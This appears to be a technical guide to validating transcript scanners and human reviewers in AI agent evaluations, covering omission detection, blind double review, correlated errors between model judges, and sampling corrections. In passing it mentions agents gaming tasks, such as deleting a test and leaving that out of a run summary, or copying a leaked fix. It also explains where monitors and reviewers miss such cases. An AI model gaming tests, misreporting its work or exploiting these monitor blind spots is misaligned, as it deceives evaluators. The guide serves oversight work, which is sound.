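Checkers that are good at detecting false statements can be bad at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues created 500 pairs of medical notes from consultation transcripts. Each pair had one intact note and one with a single error, either a missing fact or added or altered content. They tested eight versions of a judge that read the transcript and one note at a time.

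When the error was added or altered content, the judges ranked the flawed note below the intact one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers suggest that the judges did worse on omissions because an omission, unlike a false statement, gives the judge nothing to compare with the transcript.

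Asking the judge to look for missing information, changing the answer format and asking eight times raised the ranking score slightly. None of these changes produced a judge that could reliably identify a single note with an omission. The researchers did better by listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note:

| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
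|---|---|---|
| Best-ranking of the eight judges | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate steps: list facts without the note, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks facts | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The step-by-step method also identifies the missing fact, so a person can check the flag quickly. The single prompt found more omissions and cost about a tenth as much for one note, but it needed a large reasoning budget. The eight judges ran without a reasoning budget, so extra computation may explain part of the single prompt's advantage. The choice of model also mattered. With a Gemini model as the judge, one of the eight designs flagged about 20% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 1% to 4% of intact notes.

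Even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the flawed notes. Omissions were particularly hard to find when another part of the note still mentioned the missing fact. An omission could be similarly hard to find in a run summary that mentions a deleted test in passing but leaves the deletion out of its account of how the agent passed.

The facts on the list need to be chosen carefully. A simpler version of the method extracted about 62 facts per consultation, regardless of importance, and flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. Two models that graded the same facts by importance agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.18. With a written rubric, two other models reached 0.66 on a larger set. An evaluator should therefore define material events in writing before anyone lists them.

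There are reasons to be cautious about these results. The lead author has an address at Composo, and the team uses one of the tested judges in its own commercial work. The benchmark and the successful methods both rely on lists of facts, which could favour those methods. To check this, a doctor reviewed ten notes on which the step-by-step method and the best of the eight judges disagreed. The doctor, who did not know which had given which verdict, sided with the step-by-step method every time, but was also one of the paper's authors.

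Another study of medical summaries supports searching for omissions separately. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a detector that learned which facts matter from summaries clinicians had written before language models were common. In a blinded review of 25 hospital admissions, clinicians confirmed that the detector had found an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline based on a language model. Evaluators probably lack a comparable archive of human-written summaries of agent runs, so they would have to define for themselves which facts matter.

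Karkehabadi and colleagues instead changed one fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and measured how much this lowered the probability a language model assigned to the existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary contains the fact. With several replacements per fact, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best method that used only the text. But rewording the source without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities. After they adjusted for this in a version with one replacement per fact, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62. They also limited each source to 3,500 characters, a small fraction of a long agent transcript.

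Omissions should be hard to detect in summaries of agent runs, as they are for medical notes and meetings, because a missing event leaves no text to check. Detection rates may differ, though, because agent transcripts are often much longer and mix tool results with the agent's own claims about them.

### Tracing claims in a Docent report

Transluce's tool Docent applies the first kind of check to whole collections of runs. Its agent combines database queries, for example on scores, with a language model's reading of individual transcripts. It sets out this work in a reading plan, which Transluce calls the audit trail. A reviewer can use the plan to trace a claim in the report back to the runs it is based on. If users set Docent to accept the plan automatically, nobody checks the choice of runs before the analysis starts.

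Each step in the plan can cite only the items it received directly. Suppose the first step reads 200 failed runs and describes each failure, the second sorts the descriptions into categories, and the third writes the report from the categories. The third step cannot cite the runs because it received only the categories. To check a claim, the reviewer has to go from the report to a category, then to a description, then to the transcript. An error can enter at any step, even if the citations at the next one are correct.

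The reviewer also has to read some runs that the agent did not cite, because it may have overlooked relevant ones. To measure how common a behaviour is, Transluce recommends building a judge with a detailed rubric. An evaluator can run that judge on every transcript and validate it like any other scanner.

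## Independent review by a second person or model

The reference labels used to measure a tool's accuracy can be wrong. If only one person has labelled the transcripts, nobody can tell that person's mistakes from the tool's. A second reviewer reveals some of these mistakes, but only if the two work independently.

### Blind double review

The full procedure has five steps:

1. **Fix the rubric.** The reviewers label a few practice transcripts together, discuss the unclear ones and rewrite the definitions. After that the rubric stays as it is, and the practice transcripts don't count towards the result.
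2. **Label separately and blind.** Both reviewers label every transcript. Neither sees the other's labels or the automated one. Dubois and colleagues add that reviewers ideally shouldn't know what result the researchers expect, and that researchers who validate their own scanners should shuffle the transcripts. It helps to give each reviewer a different order, because reviewers who tire at the end of the same list will miss the same cases.
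3. **Measure agreement.** This has to happen before the reviewers talk to each other. Kappa works for two reviewers. For larger groups, Dubois and colleagues suggest Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, which apply the same idea to several people.
4. **Adjudicate.** A third person can decide each disagreement, or the two reviewers can discuss it. Larger groups can take a majority vote or use the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers over several rounds after seeing the group's anonymous answers.
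5. **Keep the original labels.** As with corrections to a detector's labels, the final label goes beside the originals, with the reason for the decision.

The adjudicator should also record why the reviewers disagreed. If one of them overlooked a message, correcting that reviewer's label is enough. If they read the rubric differently, the adjudicator has to clarify it, and someone has to recheck every label the clarification affects, including those the reviewers agreed on.

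Reviewers can read a transcript carefully and still not know how to grade it. In one hacking task that Mohl and colleagues examined, the agent knew a program's secret key from its training data and used it to break in. The human grader and both scanners could not determine whether this was a leaked answer or fair use of public knowledge, and all three gave it a 1 on the scale from 0 to 3. More reading would not have settled the question, because the answer depends on what the benchmark's designers wanted to test.

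Reviewing every label twice roughly doubles the labelling work, and not every label needs it. Dubois and colleagues consider one careful person enough for objective facts, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but ask for several people on matters of judgement, such as harmfulness or tone.

### When the second reviewer only confirms

It takes less work to show the second reviewer the existing labels and ask whether they are right. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses this method. It simulates a small world where language-model agents gather food, trade, fight and leave written notes for one another. A language model reads each agent's log and tags events such as "conflict" or "deception", with a quotation for each. In a second pass, a model checks the tags against the log.

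The audit prompt instructs the model to "VERIFY, not to re-annotate from scratch". For each existing tag, the model returns "pass", "fail" or "revise". The software discards failed tags, and a "revise" verdict must include a complete replacement tag. Every verdict must carry the number of an existing tag, so the auditor cannot add a tag for an event that the first pass missed. It could only mention the event in its closing comment on overall quality.

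Suppose a log contains 100 real events, and the first pass tags 80 of them along with 20 that did not happen. The audit removes 15 of the false tags and, by mistake, two of the true ones. Precision, the share of tags that are correct, rises from 80% to 94% (78 of 83), but sensitivity, the share of real events that are tagged, falls from 80% to 78%.

The auditor also starts from the first pass's reading of the log, because the tag comes with a description, a quotation and a confidence score. The prompt includes useful checks, such as whether the quotation supports the tag and whether a claim of predation has a target. But its checklist also covers "misinformation", which is not a permitted tag, although a tag for deception mentions it. Two models using these prompts could disagree because of the wording alone.

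Systematic reviews collect all the research on a question, which requires reviewers to copy results from each study into a table. *Single Data Extraction Generated More Errors Than Double Data Extraction in Systematic Reviews*, a 2006 trial by Buscemi and colleagues, compared two ways of doing this. Either a second person verified the first person's entries, or two people extracted the data independently and then reconciled their entries. Verification left about 22% more errors but took 36% less time.

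Li and colleagues found a smaller difference in a larger trial, *A Randomized Trial Provided New Evidence on the Accuracy and Efficiency of Traditional vs. Electronically Annotated Abstraction Approaches in Systematic Reviews* (2019). Errors remained in 16% of items after ordinary verification and in 15% after independent extraction with adjudication, but independent extraction took about an hour longer per article. Verification may therefore be nearly as good as independent extraction for copying values out of a document. The form lists every item to be filled in, so a verifier can see when one is missing. A list of events in an agent's log has no blanks to show what was left out, so omissions are the main weakness of an audit like *TerraLingua*'s.

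### What a single reviewer misses

Systematic reviews also show how often one person overlooks a relevant item. Reviewers first read thousands of abstracts to decide which studies to keep. In a 2020 trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, *Single-Reviewer Abstract Screening Missed 13 Percent of Relevant Studies*, 280 people made nearly 25,000 such decisions:

| | Relevant studies found | Irrelevant studies rejected |
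|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 86.6% | 79.2% |
| Two reviewers | 97.5% | 68.7% |

Adding a second reviewer cut the share of missed studies from 13% to about 3%. It also left more irrelevant studies to sort out later, as would be expected if a study stays in whenever either reviewer wants to keep it.

Individual reviewers vary widely in how much they miss. In a 2019 overview, *Single Screening Versus Conventional Double Screening for Study Selection in Systematic Reviews*, Waffenschmidt and colleagues compared results for 23 single reviewers. The median share of missed studies was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for the others, and one person missed 58%. An evaluator who relies on one reviewer can't tell from that person's labels whether the reviewer is a good one.

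People are more likely to miss something when they seldom find it. In the 2005 paper *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in 100 did.

Experts show the same pattern. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports a study of breast-cancer screening. Radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in a test set where half the cases were cancers, and 30% when the researchers slipped the same cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare. Both studies used images, and transcript reviewers can reread a passage, so the rates may not apply to them. But the results are a reason to doubt a reviewer's sensitivity when it was measured on a test set full of true cases. The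 same reviewer may miss more when only five of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating.

**Errors suggested by a visible label.** Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. Dratsch and colleagues tested it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, published in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong:

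| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A reviewer who sees a scanner's label is in a similar position. If that reviewer also supplies the reference label, the scanner's mistakes can go uncounted in its accuracy figures.

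Reviewer fatigue is a bigger problem with long transcripts, where the decisive event can be one line among several hundred messages. A tired reviewer is more likely to miss an event than to imagine one, so fatigue probably lowers sensitivity more than specificity.

Someone who misunderstands a definition in the rubric will apply the mistake consistently, and rereading their own labels will not reveal it. Adeniji and colleagues encountered this when two blind annotators judged, for 60 of the calculator faults, whether the agent had silently replaced a wrong result.

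One annotator labelled ten replacements as silent that the detector had not flagged. Eight of these did not meet the definition because the agent had repeated the calculation. The other annotator labelled all eight correctly. The detector's estimated sensitivity was 50% using the first annotator's labels, 83% after removing the eight cases from those labels, and 71% using the other annotator's labels. With only the first annotator, the researchers could have reported that the detector missed half of the silent replacements, when much of the apparent shortfall came from errors in the reference labels.

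### The human labels in the faulty-tool study

Before that blind exercise, one author had reviewed 90 transcripts with the automatic labels visible and, for 67 of the transcripts, confirmed all the labels in one step. The table compares this review with the blind one, in which the two annotators labelled 40 randomly chosen transcripts. Each cell shows how often the two sides agreed, and some totals are smaller because a question did not apply or had no clear answer.

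| Label | Detector and first reviewer | Detector and annotator A | Detector and annotator B | Annotators A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 67 of 67 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Recovered from a fault | 19 of 19 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Fault mattered to the answer | 18 of 18 | 18 of 21 | 21 of 21 | 19 of 22 |
| Checked the tool's result | 67 of 81 | 31 of 40 | 27 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

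The perfect score for correct answers in the first review comes entirely from the one-step confirmations. The score alone is weak evidence, because a reviewer who clicked "confirm" without reading would have produced the same figure. The blind annotators then agreed with the detector on all 40 transcripts, which does support the score.

The one-step confirmations matter more for the label that records whether the agent checked a tool's result. The detector and the first reviewer agreed on 67 transcripts, the same number that were confirmed in one step. If every confirmation counted as an agreement on this label, the reviewer disagreed with the detector on all 14 other transcripts. The 83% agreement would then reflect how often the reviewer decided to step in, and any error the reviewer missed in the 67 would count in the detector's favour.

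The reviewer chose which transcripts to review and probably favoured difficult cases. This biased the kappa in the other direction, so the published value of 0.29 could be too high or too low. The blind annotators worked from a random sample, and their kappas with the detector were 0.28 and −0.18.

Those two annotators agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 transcripts, a kappa of 0.29. A kappa this low between people limits what anyone can conclude about the tool. Annotator A agreed with the detector about as often as with annotator B, so the low score doesn't by itself show that the detector was worse than a person at this task. The table shows that all three gave the same label to 24 transcripts. The detector differed from both annotators on 6, annotator A differed from the other two on 3, and annotator B differed from the other two on 7.

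The 6 transcripts are the best evidence of detector errors because two people independently reached the same conclusion. The other 10 disagreements need an adjudicator and probably a better definition. For example, the rubric has to specify whether an agent has "checked" a result if it explains why the result is wrong but does not recalculate it. Until then, choosing a different annotator could considerably change the detector's measured accuracy.

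In all 20 transcripts they could compare, the annotators agreed on whether the agent had recovered from a fault. The detector's few disagreements with them on this question look like detector errors, and the perfect agreement in the first review was too favourable, as the researchers had warned.

### Graders who could see the scanner's output

Mohl and colleagues' graders worked on the development set without the scanners but could see the scanners' output on the test set. For both sets, they discussed ambiguous transcripts as a group.

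If a grader sees a scanner's output, the scanner's measured sensitivity and precision can both rise even though the scanner hasn't changed. Suppose there are 60 real flaws. A scanner finds 40, misses 20 and raises 20 false alarms, so its sensitivity and precision are both 67%. A grader who sees the output accepts 5 of the false alarms as real flaws and overlooks 8 of the flaws that the scanner missed. The scanner now appears to be right in 45 of its 60 flags, a precision of 75%, and to have found 45 of 57 flaws, a sensitivity of 79%.

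The published results may show this effect. For ambiguous answer formats, the weighted kappa between GPT-5.4's scanner and the graders was 0.19 on the development set and 0.74 on the test set. Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.14 to 0.49. F1 increased much less, from 0.25 to 0.30 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.25 to 0.37 for Sonnet 4.6. F1 depends only on whether a grade is at least 2, while weighted kappa uses all four grades, so kappa would be expected to rise more than F1 if graders tended to adopt the scanner's exact grade. But for leaked answers, GPT-5.4's kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.40. The test set also contained different benchmarks, so the comparison cannot show whether the graders' behaviour or the change of benchmarks caused the increases.

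Graders who can't see the scanner's output may also miss real problems that it found. Mohl and colleagues report that their scanners found some problems that people would have struggled to find unaided. In one transcript, an agent searched a project's version history, found the official fix and copied it, including its comments. If a blind grader overlooks something like this, a correct flag counts as a false alarm, and the scanner looks less precise than it is.

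An evaluator can have each grader record a blind label before seeing the scanner's evidence, then a second label afterwards, with a reason for any change. The blind labels show how well the graders and the scanner agree when they work independently. The second labels can take account of evidence that the graders missed and the scanner found. The difference between the two sets shows how much the scanner influenced the graders.

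### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Comparing the findings of two independent reviewers can also give an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors in a set of transcripts and the other finds 15, with 12 errors in common. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 different errors.

The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 20, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the errors, the 15 they found are 60% of the total:

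estimated total = (20 × 15) / 12 = 25

About two errors therefore remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Small changes in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had shared only 10 errors, the estimate would be 30 errors in total, 5 of them unseen. The errors also have to be real, because false alarms raised by one reviewer lower the share of errors that overlap and inflate the estimate.

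The calculation assumes that one reviewer is equally likely to find an error whether or not the other found it, which is seldom true. Suppose the transcripts contain 10 further errors in a programming language that neither reviewer can read. The reviewers still find 20 and 15 errors, with 12 in common, so the estimate stays at 25 although the real total is now 35. Shared training, a shared rubric or the same missing context makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

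Mohl and colleagues' development set allows a test of the method, because people had graded its transcripts without using the scanners. In the table, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 are the two reviewers. The table includes only confirmed flaws, and its overlaps and estimates are derived from the published counts.

| | Invented example | Leaked answers | Ambiguous answer formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by one reviewer | 20 | 17 | 4 |
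| Found by the other | 15 | 15 | 11 |
| Found by both | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Found by at least one | 23 | 20 | 11 |
| Estimated total | 25 | 21 | 11 |
| Total according to people | unknown | 32 | 18 |

For leaked answers, the method predicts that the two scanners missed about one flaw, but people found 12 that both had missed. For ambiguous formats, it predicts that they missed none, but people found 7. The people may have missed some too, which would make the estimates even further off.

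Human reviewers share blind spots too, though the effect seems smaller in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial of abstract screening. A single reviewer missed 13.4% of relevant studies. If two reviewers' misses were unrelated, both would miss 1.8% (0.134 × 0.134), but pairs actually missed 2.5%.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer reads only tool outputs and the other reads only the agent's messages, they will find few of the same errors, even if together they find nearly all of them. Reviewers usually do the same job from the same material, and in that case the estimate is better treated as a minimum.

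### Combining two scanners

When two scanners disagree about a transcript, an evaluator has to decide whether to flag it. Flagging every transcript that either scanner flags finds more true cases but includes the false alarms of both. Flagging only the transcripts that both scanners flag removes many false alarms but misses the true cases that only one of them found.

Mohl and colleagues tried two such rules on their test set. One flagged a transcript if either scanner graded it 2 or higher. The other averaged the two grades, apparently rounding down, and flagged the transcript if the result was at least 2.

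| Flaw | Sensitivity, better single scanner | Sensitivity, either flags | Precision, better single scanner | Precision, averaged grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Ambiguous answer formats | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Guessable answers | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Faulty tools | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Most of the gains are small, and the confidence intervals are wide. For ambiguous formats, the interval for the sensitivity of the "either" rule runs from 0.40 to 0.89. Mohl and colleagues write that combinations often did better than either scanner alone. On the test set, this is true of sensitivity or precision taken separately, but the best combination had a higher F1 than the better single scanner for only one of the four flaws, ambiguous formats (0.40 compared with 0.37).

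Averaging is also looser than requiring agreement, because grades of 3 and 1 average to 2 even though one scanner found no clear violation. For leaked answers, the averaging rule found 36 confirmed violations, while Sonnet 4.6 alone had flagged only 32, so a rule requiring both scanners to flag each one could not have found more than 32. Requiring agreement would have kept 31 true flags and 10 false ones in the reviewed sample, a precision of 76%.

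In the same sample, a second scanner added little. GPT-5.4 found 52 of the 62 confirmed cases of leaked answers. Adding Sonnet 4.6 under the "either" rule caught one more case and produced 10 more false alarms.

### Sending the disagreements to a person

Disagreements between scanners may be more useful for choosing which transcripts people should review than for producing a combined label. In the development set for leaked answers, the two scanners agreed on 266 transcripts and disagreed on 32. People had found violations in 8 of those 32 (25%), compared with 24 of the 266 (9%).

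The published counts show what would have happened if a person had settled the 32 disagreements correctly and accepted the scanners' shared label everywhere else:

| Rule | Violations found (of 32) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either scanner flags | 20 | 28 |
| Averaged grades | 15 | 4 |
| A person settles disagreements | 20 | 4 |

The person would have read roughly one transcript in nine, removing 24 of the "either" rule's 28 false alarms without lowering its sensitivity. The 12 violations that both scanners missed would still go undetected, because nobody would read those transcripts.

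Disagreements often have a common cause. The weighted kappa between the two scanners for faulty tools in the test set was only 0.18. GPT-5.4 frequently misclassified CORE-Bench's intended setup problems as tool failures, while Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated them as part of the task. An adjudicator can settle such a group of disagreements with a single decision.

### Running the same model twice

Repeating a scan with the same model is simpler than adding another model, but the second opinion is less independent. For leaked answers in the development set, the weighted kappa between repeated runs of GPT-5.4 was 0.74. For the same flaw and transcripts, Mohl and colleagues describe agreement between GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 as comparable to each model's agreement with people, which was only 0.50 for GPT-5.4 and 0.42 for Sonnet 4.6. They also found that agreement between two models was a better sign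 that a label was right than agreement between two runs of one model.

Repeating a scan with the same model reveals labels that depend on chance. But if the model misinterprets the task in one run, it will probably do the same in the other, and the matching labels will look like confirmation.

### Correlated errors between models

Two different models can make the same mistakes too. If they miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the true cases, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

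m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two models each miss 20% of cases and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same 4% of cases. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss the same 12%. An evaluator who assumed the misses were unrelated would expect the pair to find 96% of cases, but it would find only 88%.

A correlation of 0.5 between two reviewers' misses is realistic. On leaked answers in the development set, GPT-5.4 missed 15 of the 32 violations and Sonnet 4.6 missed 17. If their misses had been unrelated, both models would have missed about 8 of the same violations. They both missed 12, which gives a correlation of 0.51, even though the models come from different companies.

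Research on multiple-choice tests suggests that this is a general problem. Goel, Struber and colleagues examined it in their 2025 paper *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers designed a measure that subtracts this agreement, much as kappa subtracts chance. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 64% of questions and will choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%. Their expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is

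(0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.28

The published measure applies the same principle to the probabilities that the models assign to each option, rather than to their final choices. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for those models' accuracy.

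Later in 2025, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of this correlation may come from tempting wrong answers or mistakes in the answer key, which would mislead people as well.

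These figures show that choosing models from two companies does not guarantee independence, but they come from exam questions, so they do not predict how often two scanners will overlook the same refusal or leaked answer in a transcript. An evaluator can measure the overlap by running both scanners on transcripts that people have labelled blind and recording which true cases each one misses. The most accurate candidate is not always the best second scanner. If the current scanner misses 20 cases, a candidate that finds 10 of them adds more than one with higher overall accuracy that finds only 2, provided its extra false alarms are few enough for someone to check.

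## Choosing which records to check and correcting the reported rate

People can read only some of an evaluation's transcripts, and how to choose them depends on the aim. Someone looking for faults should read the most suspicious ones. Dubois and colleagues suggest runs that came close to a message limit, successes that took surprisingly few steps, and runs by models that failed easy tasks while solving harder ones. They also advise oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a set of conversations.

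These choices turn up more faults per hour of reading, but the share of suspicious transcripts that contain faults does not show how common faults are overall. To estimate the overall rate, the evaluator has to draw transcripts at random, or at least know how likely each one was to be drawn.

### Ruling out a high fault rate

Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample and finds no faults. If a share p of all transcripts is faulty, each transcript drawn has a chance of p × sensitivity of producing a detected fault. The chance that n transcripts produce none is

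(1 − p × sensitivity)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the sample needed to rule out a fault rate of p with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × sensitivity)

| Fault rate to rule out | Perfect reviewer | Sensitivity 0.8 | Sensitivity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 2.5% | 119 | 149 | 239 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |

Mohl and colleagues did this calculation when planning their review, assuming a sensitivity of 0.8 for people and a cautious 0.5 for scanners. For a fault rate of 2.5%, they give sample sizes of 99 transcripts with a perfect reviewer and 199 with a sensitivity of 0.5, but those figures fit a rate of 3%.

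The method comes from acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests part of a batch of goods and accepts the batch if few enough of the tested items are defective. Auditors check invoices in a similar way.

A collection can contain faulty transcripts even if a reviewer finds none in a sample. If 1% of transcripts are faulty, a perfect reviewer who reads 59 of them will find no faults 55% of the time. The result also applies only to the collection that the sample came from, usually one model on one benchmark.

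The formula requires a random sample, independent transcripts, a realistic figure for sensitivity, and a person to verify every flag. A scanner with a specificity of 0.84 would flag about 19 of 119 clean transcripts, so without verification almost no benchmark could pass. With verification, the false alarms add reading time but do not affect the conclusion.

If the reviewer finds one fault, the sample of 59 no longer rules out a rate of 5%. To tolerate one fault, an evaluator with a perfect reviewer needs 93 transcripts and has to decide this beforehand. Extending the sample to 93 only after finding one fault in the first 59 gives the benchmark two chances to pass, so a benchmark with a true fault rate of 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

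### Estimating a fault rate and a scanner's sensitivity

Estimating how common faults are takes more reading than ruling out a high rate. Let d be the share of transcripts in which the reviewer detects a fault. The estimated fault rate is d / sensitivity, so a reviewer with a sensitivity of 0.8 who finds faults in 8% of transcripts should report 10%. If every flag is verified and the sensitivity is known, the 95% margin of error is

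1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n) / sensitivity

Estimating a true rate of 10% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points requires 147 transcripts at a sensitivity of 0.95, 177 at 0.8 and 292 at 0.5. Mohl and colleagues chose about 200.

Measuring the sensitivity itself is the most expensive task, because only true cases count towards it. With c confirmed cases and a sensitivity of s, the margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / c)

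If a scanner finds 85% of true cases, an estimate of that rate from 100 confirmed cases has a margin of error of 7 percentage points. With ten cases, the margin is 22 points. Mohl and colleagues report a margin of 8.5 points for 100 cases, but their lower bound of 0.78 fits a margin of 7 points.

The confirmed cases must include cases the scanner missed, so a reviewer can't collect them by reading only flagged transcripts. To find 100 true cases, a reviewer has to read about 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts if the prevalence is 10%, and about 10,000 if it is 1%.

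Mohl and colleagues aimed for 100 confirmed cases of each of four flaws but ended up with between 10 and 62 per flaw, even though they had deliberately picked more flagged transcripts than a random sample would contain.

### Weighting a sample that favours flagged transcripts

Picking extra flagged transcripts is a form of stratified sampling. The evaluator divides the transcripts into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Mohl and colleagues aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts per benchmark. Oversampling flagged transcripts finds more true cases for the same effort, but the reviewed set doesn't resemble the whole collection, so the evaluator has to weight the results.

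Suppose a scanner flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and a person reviews 50 flagged and 50 unflagged ones:

| | Transcripts | Reviewed | True cases found | Weight | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 30 | 100/50 = 2 | 60 |
| Unflagged | 900 | 50 | 1 | 900/50 = 18 | 18 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 31 | | 78 |

Each reviewed transcript is weighted by the number of transcripts it represents, which is two in the flagged group and 18 in the unflagged group. With these weights, the scanner's estimated sensitivity is 60/78, or 77%. Without them, it would be 30/31, or 97%, and the estimated prevalence would be 31% instead of 7.8%. Precision is 60% either way because it depends only on the flagged group.

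The 77% estimate depends heavily on one unflagged transcript. If the reviewer had found no true cases in the unflagged group, the estimated sensitivity would have been 100%, compared with 63% for two cases and 53% for three. Finding one case in 50 is compatible with a true share of between about 0.05% and 10.6% of the unflagged transcripts, so the scanner may have missed anywhere from fewer than one case to 96. Even if exactly 60 of the flagged transcripts are true cases, the sensitivity could therefore be anything from 39% to 99%.

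Reading the other 50 flagged transcripts would hardly narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group. If the reviewer instead read 200 unflagged transcripts and found four true cases, the estimate would still be 77%, but the range would shrink to between 57% and 92%.

The table shows how much the weights can affect GPT-5.4's sensitivity on Mohl and colleagues' test set. The unweighted figures were calculated from their published counts.

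| Flaw | Found | Missed | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | 52 | 10 | 84% | 70% |
| Ambiguous answer formats | 14 | 6 | 70% | 25% |
| Guessable answers | 18 | 1 | 95% | 93% |
| Tool failures | 9 | 1 | 90% | 74% |

For ambiguous formats, the weighted estimate is much lower because each missed case represents several unread transcripts. If each of the 14 cases found represented only itself, a sensitivity of 25% would mean the six missed cases represented about 42 cases. For tool failures, a single missed case lowers the estimate from 100% to 74%, and the confidence interval runs from 42% to 100%.

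### Several runs of the same task

The formulas so far treat every transcript as independent evidence. But evaluations often run each task several times, and runs of the same task tend to share faults. For example, if a task's instructions leave out the answer format, every run of that task will have that problem.

Within-task correlation measures how alike the runs are. At 0, two runs of the same task are no more likely to share a label than runs of different tasks, and at 1 they always share it. With k runs per task and a correlation of r, n transcripts carry as much information as

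n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. For 200 transcripts from 20 tasks, with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, this is 200/5.5, or about 36. If 10% of the transcripts are faulty, the margin of error is 9.8 points, compared with 4.2 points for 200 independent transcripts.

Repeated runs also weaken the evidence from a search that finds no faults. Suppose a reviewer finds none in 60 transcripts, which are ten runs each of six tasks. If faults lie in the tasks and appear in every run, the reviewer has in effect sampled only six tasks. Even if 5% of all tasks are faulty, there is a 74% chance that none of those six is, so the search can't rule out a fault rate of 5%, though 60 transcripts may seem enough to do so. An evaluator who has time to check 60 transcripts should take them from 60 different tasks where possible.

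The correlation between runs of the same task depends on the fault. Random server errors may be almost independent from run to run, while a leaked answer file may affect every run of a task. An evaluator can allow for the correlation by resampling whole tasks. A program draws a set of tasks at random, with repeats allowed, keeps all the runs of each drawn task, and recalculates the result. The spread of results over thousands of repetitions gives the confidence interval.

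Mohl and colleagues assumed independent transcripts in their planning, and remark that this may make confidence intervals too conservative, meaning too wide, when benchmark items are highly correlated. Whether that is right depends on which tasks the claim covers:

| What the 10% fault rate describes | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Tasks of this kind in general, from a sample of 20 | ± 9.8 points |
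| Calculation that assumes independence | ± 4.2 points |
| These 20 tasks only, each run ten times | ± 2.9 points |

If the claim is only about these 20 tasks, differences between tasks add no sampling error, because the sample includes every task equally. Only the variation between runs of the same task remains, so the usual calculation gives too wide a margin. The remark is correct in this case, but if the 20 tasks are a sample from a larger benchmark, or if readers will take the result as evidence about similar tasks, the usual margin is less than half as wide as it should be.

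Correlation can also help when two models attempt the same tasks. If both tend to fail the hard ones, comparing them task by task removes the effect of difficulty, so the estimated difference between them is more precise than a calculation that assumes independent transcripts would suggest.

### Correcting a flag rate

When a scanner has labelled every transcript, the share it flags is usually a biased estimate of the share of true cases. The flags consist of true cases that the scanner caught and clean transcripts that it flagged by mistake:

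flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a scanner flags 25% of transcripts and has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.84, the values for GPT-5.4 on leaked answers. The corrected rate is 0.09/0.54, or 17%. With these error rates, the raw flag rate is too high when the true rate is below about 35%, and too low above that.

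The published interval for this specificity runs from 0.82 to 0.86. The corrected rate is 13% at the lower end and 20% at the upper end. It also falls from 21% to 13% as sensitivity rises across its interval, from 0.58 to 0.84.

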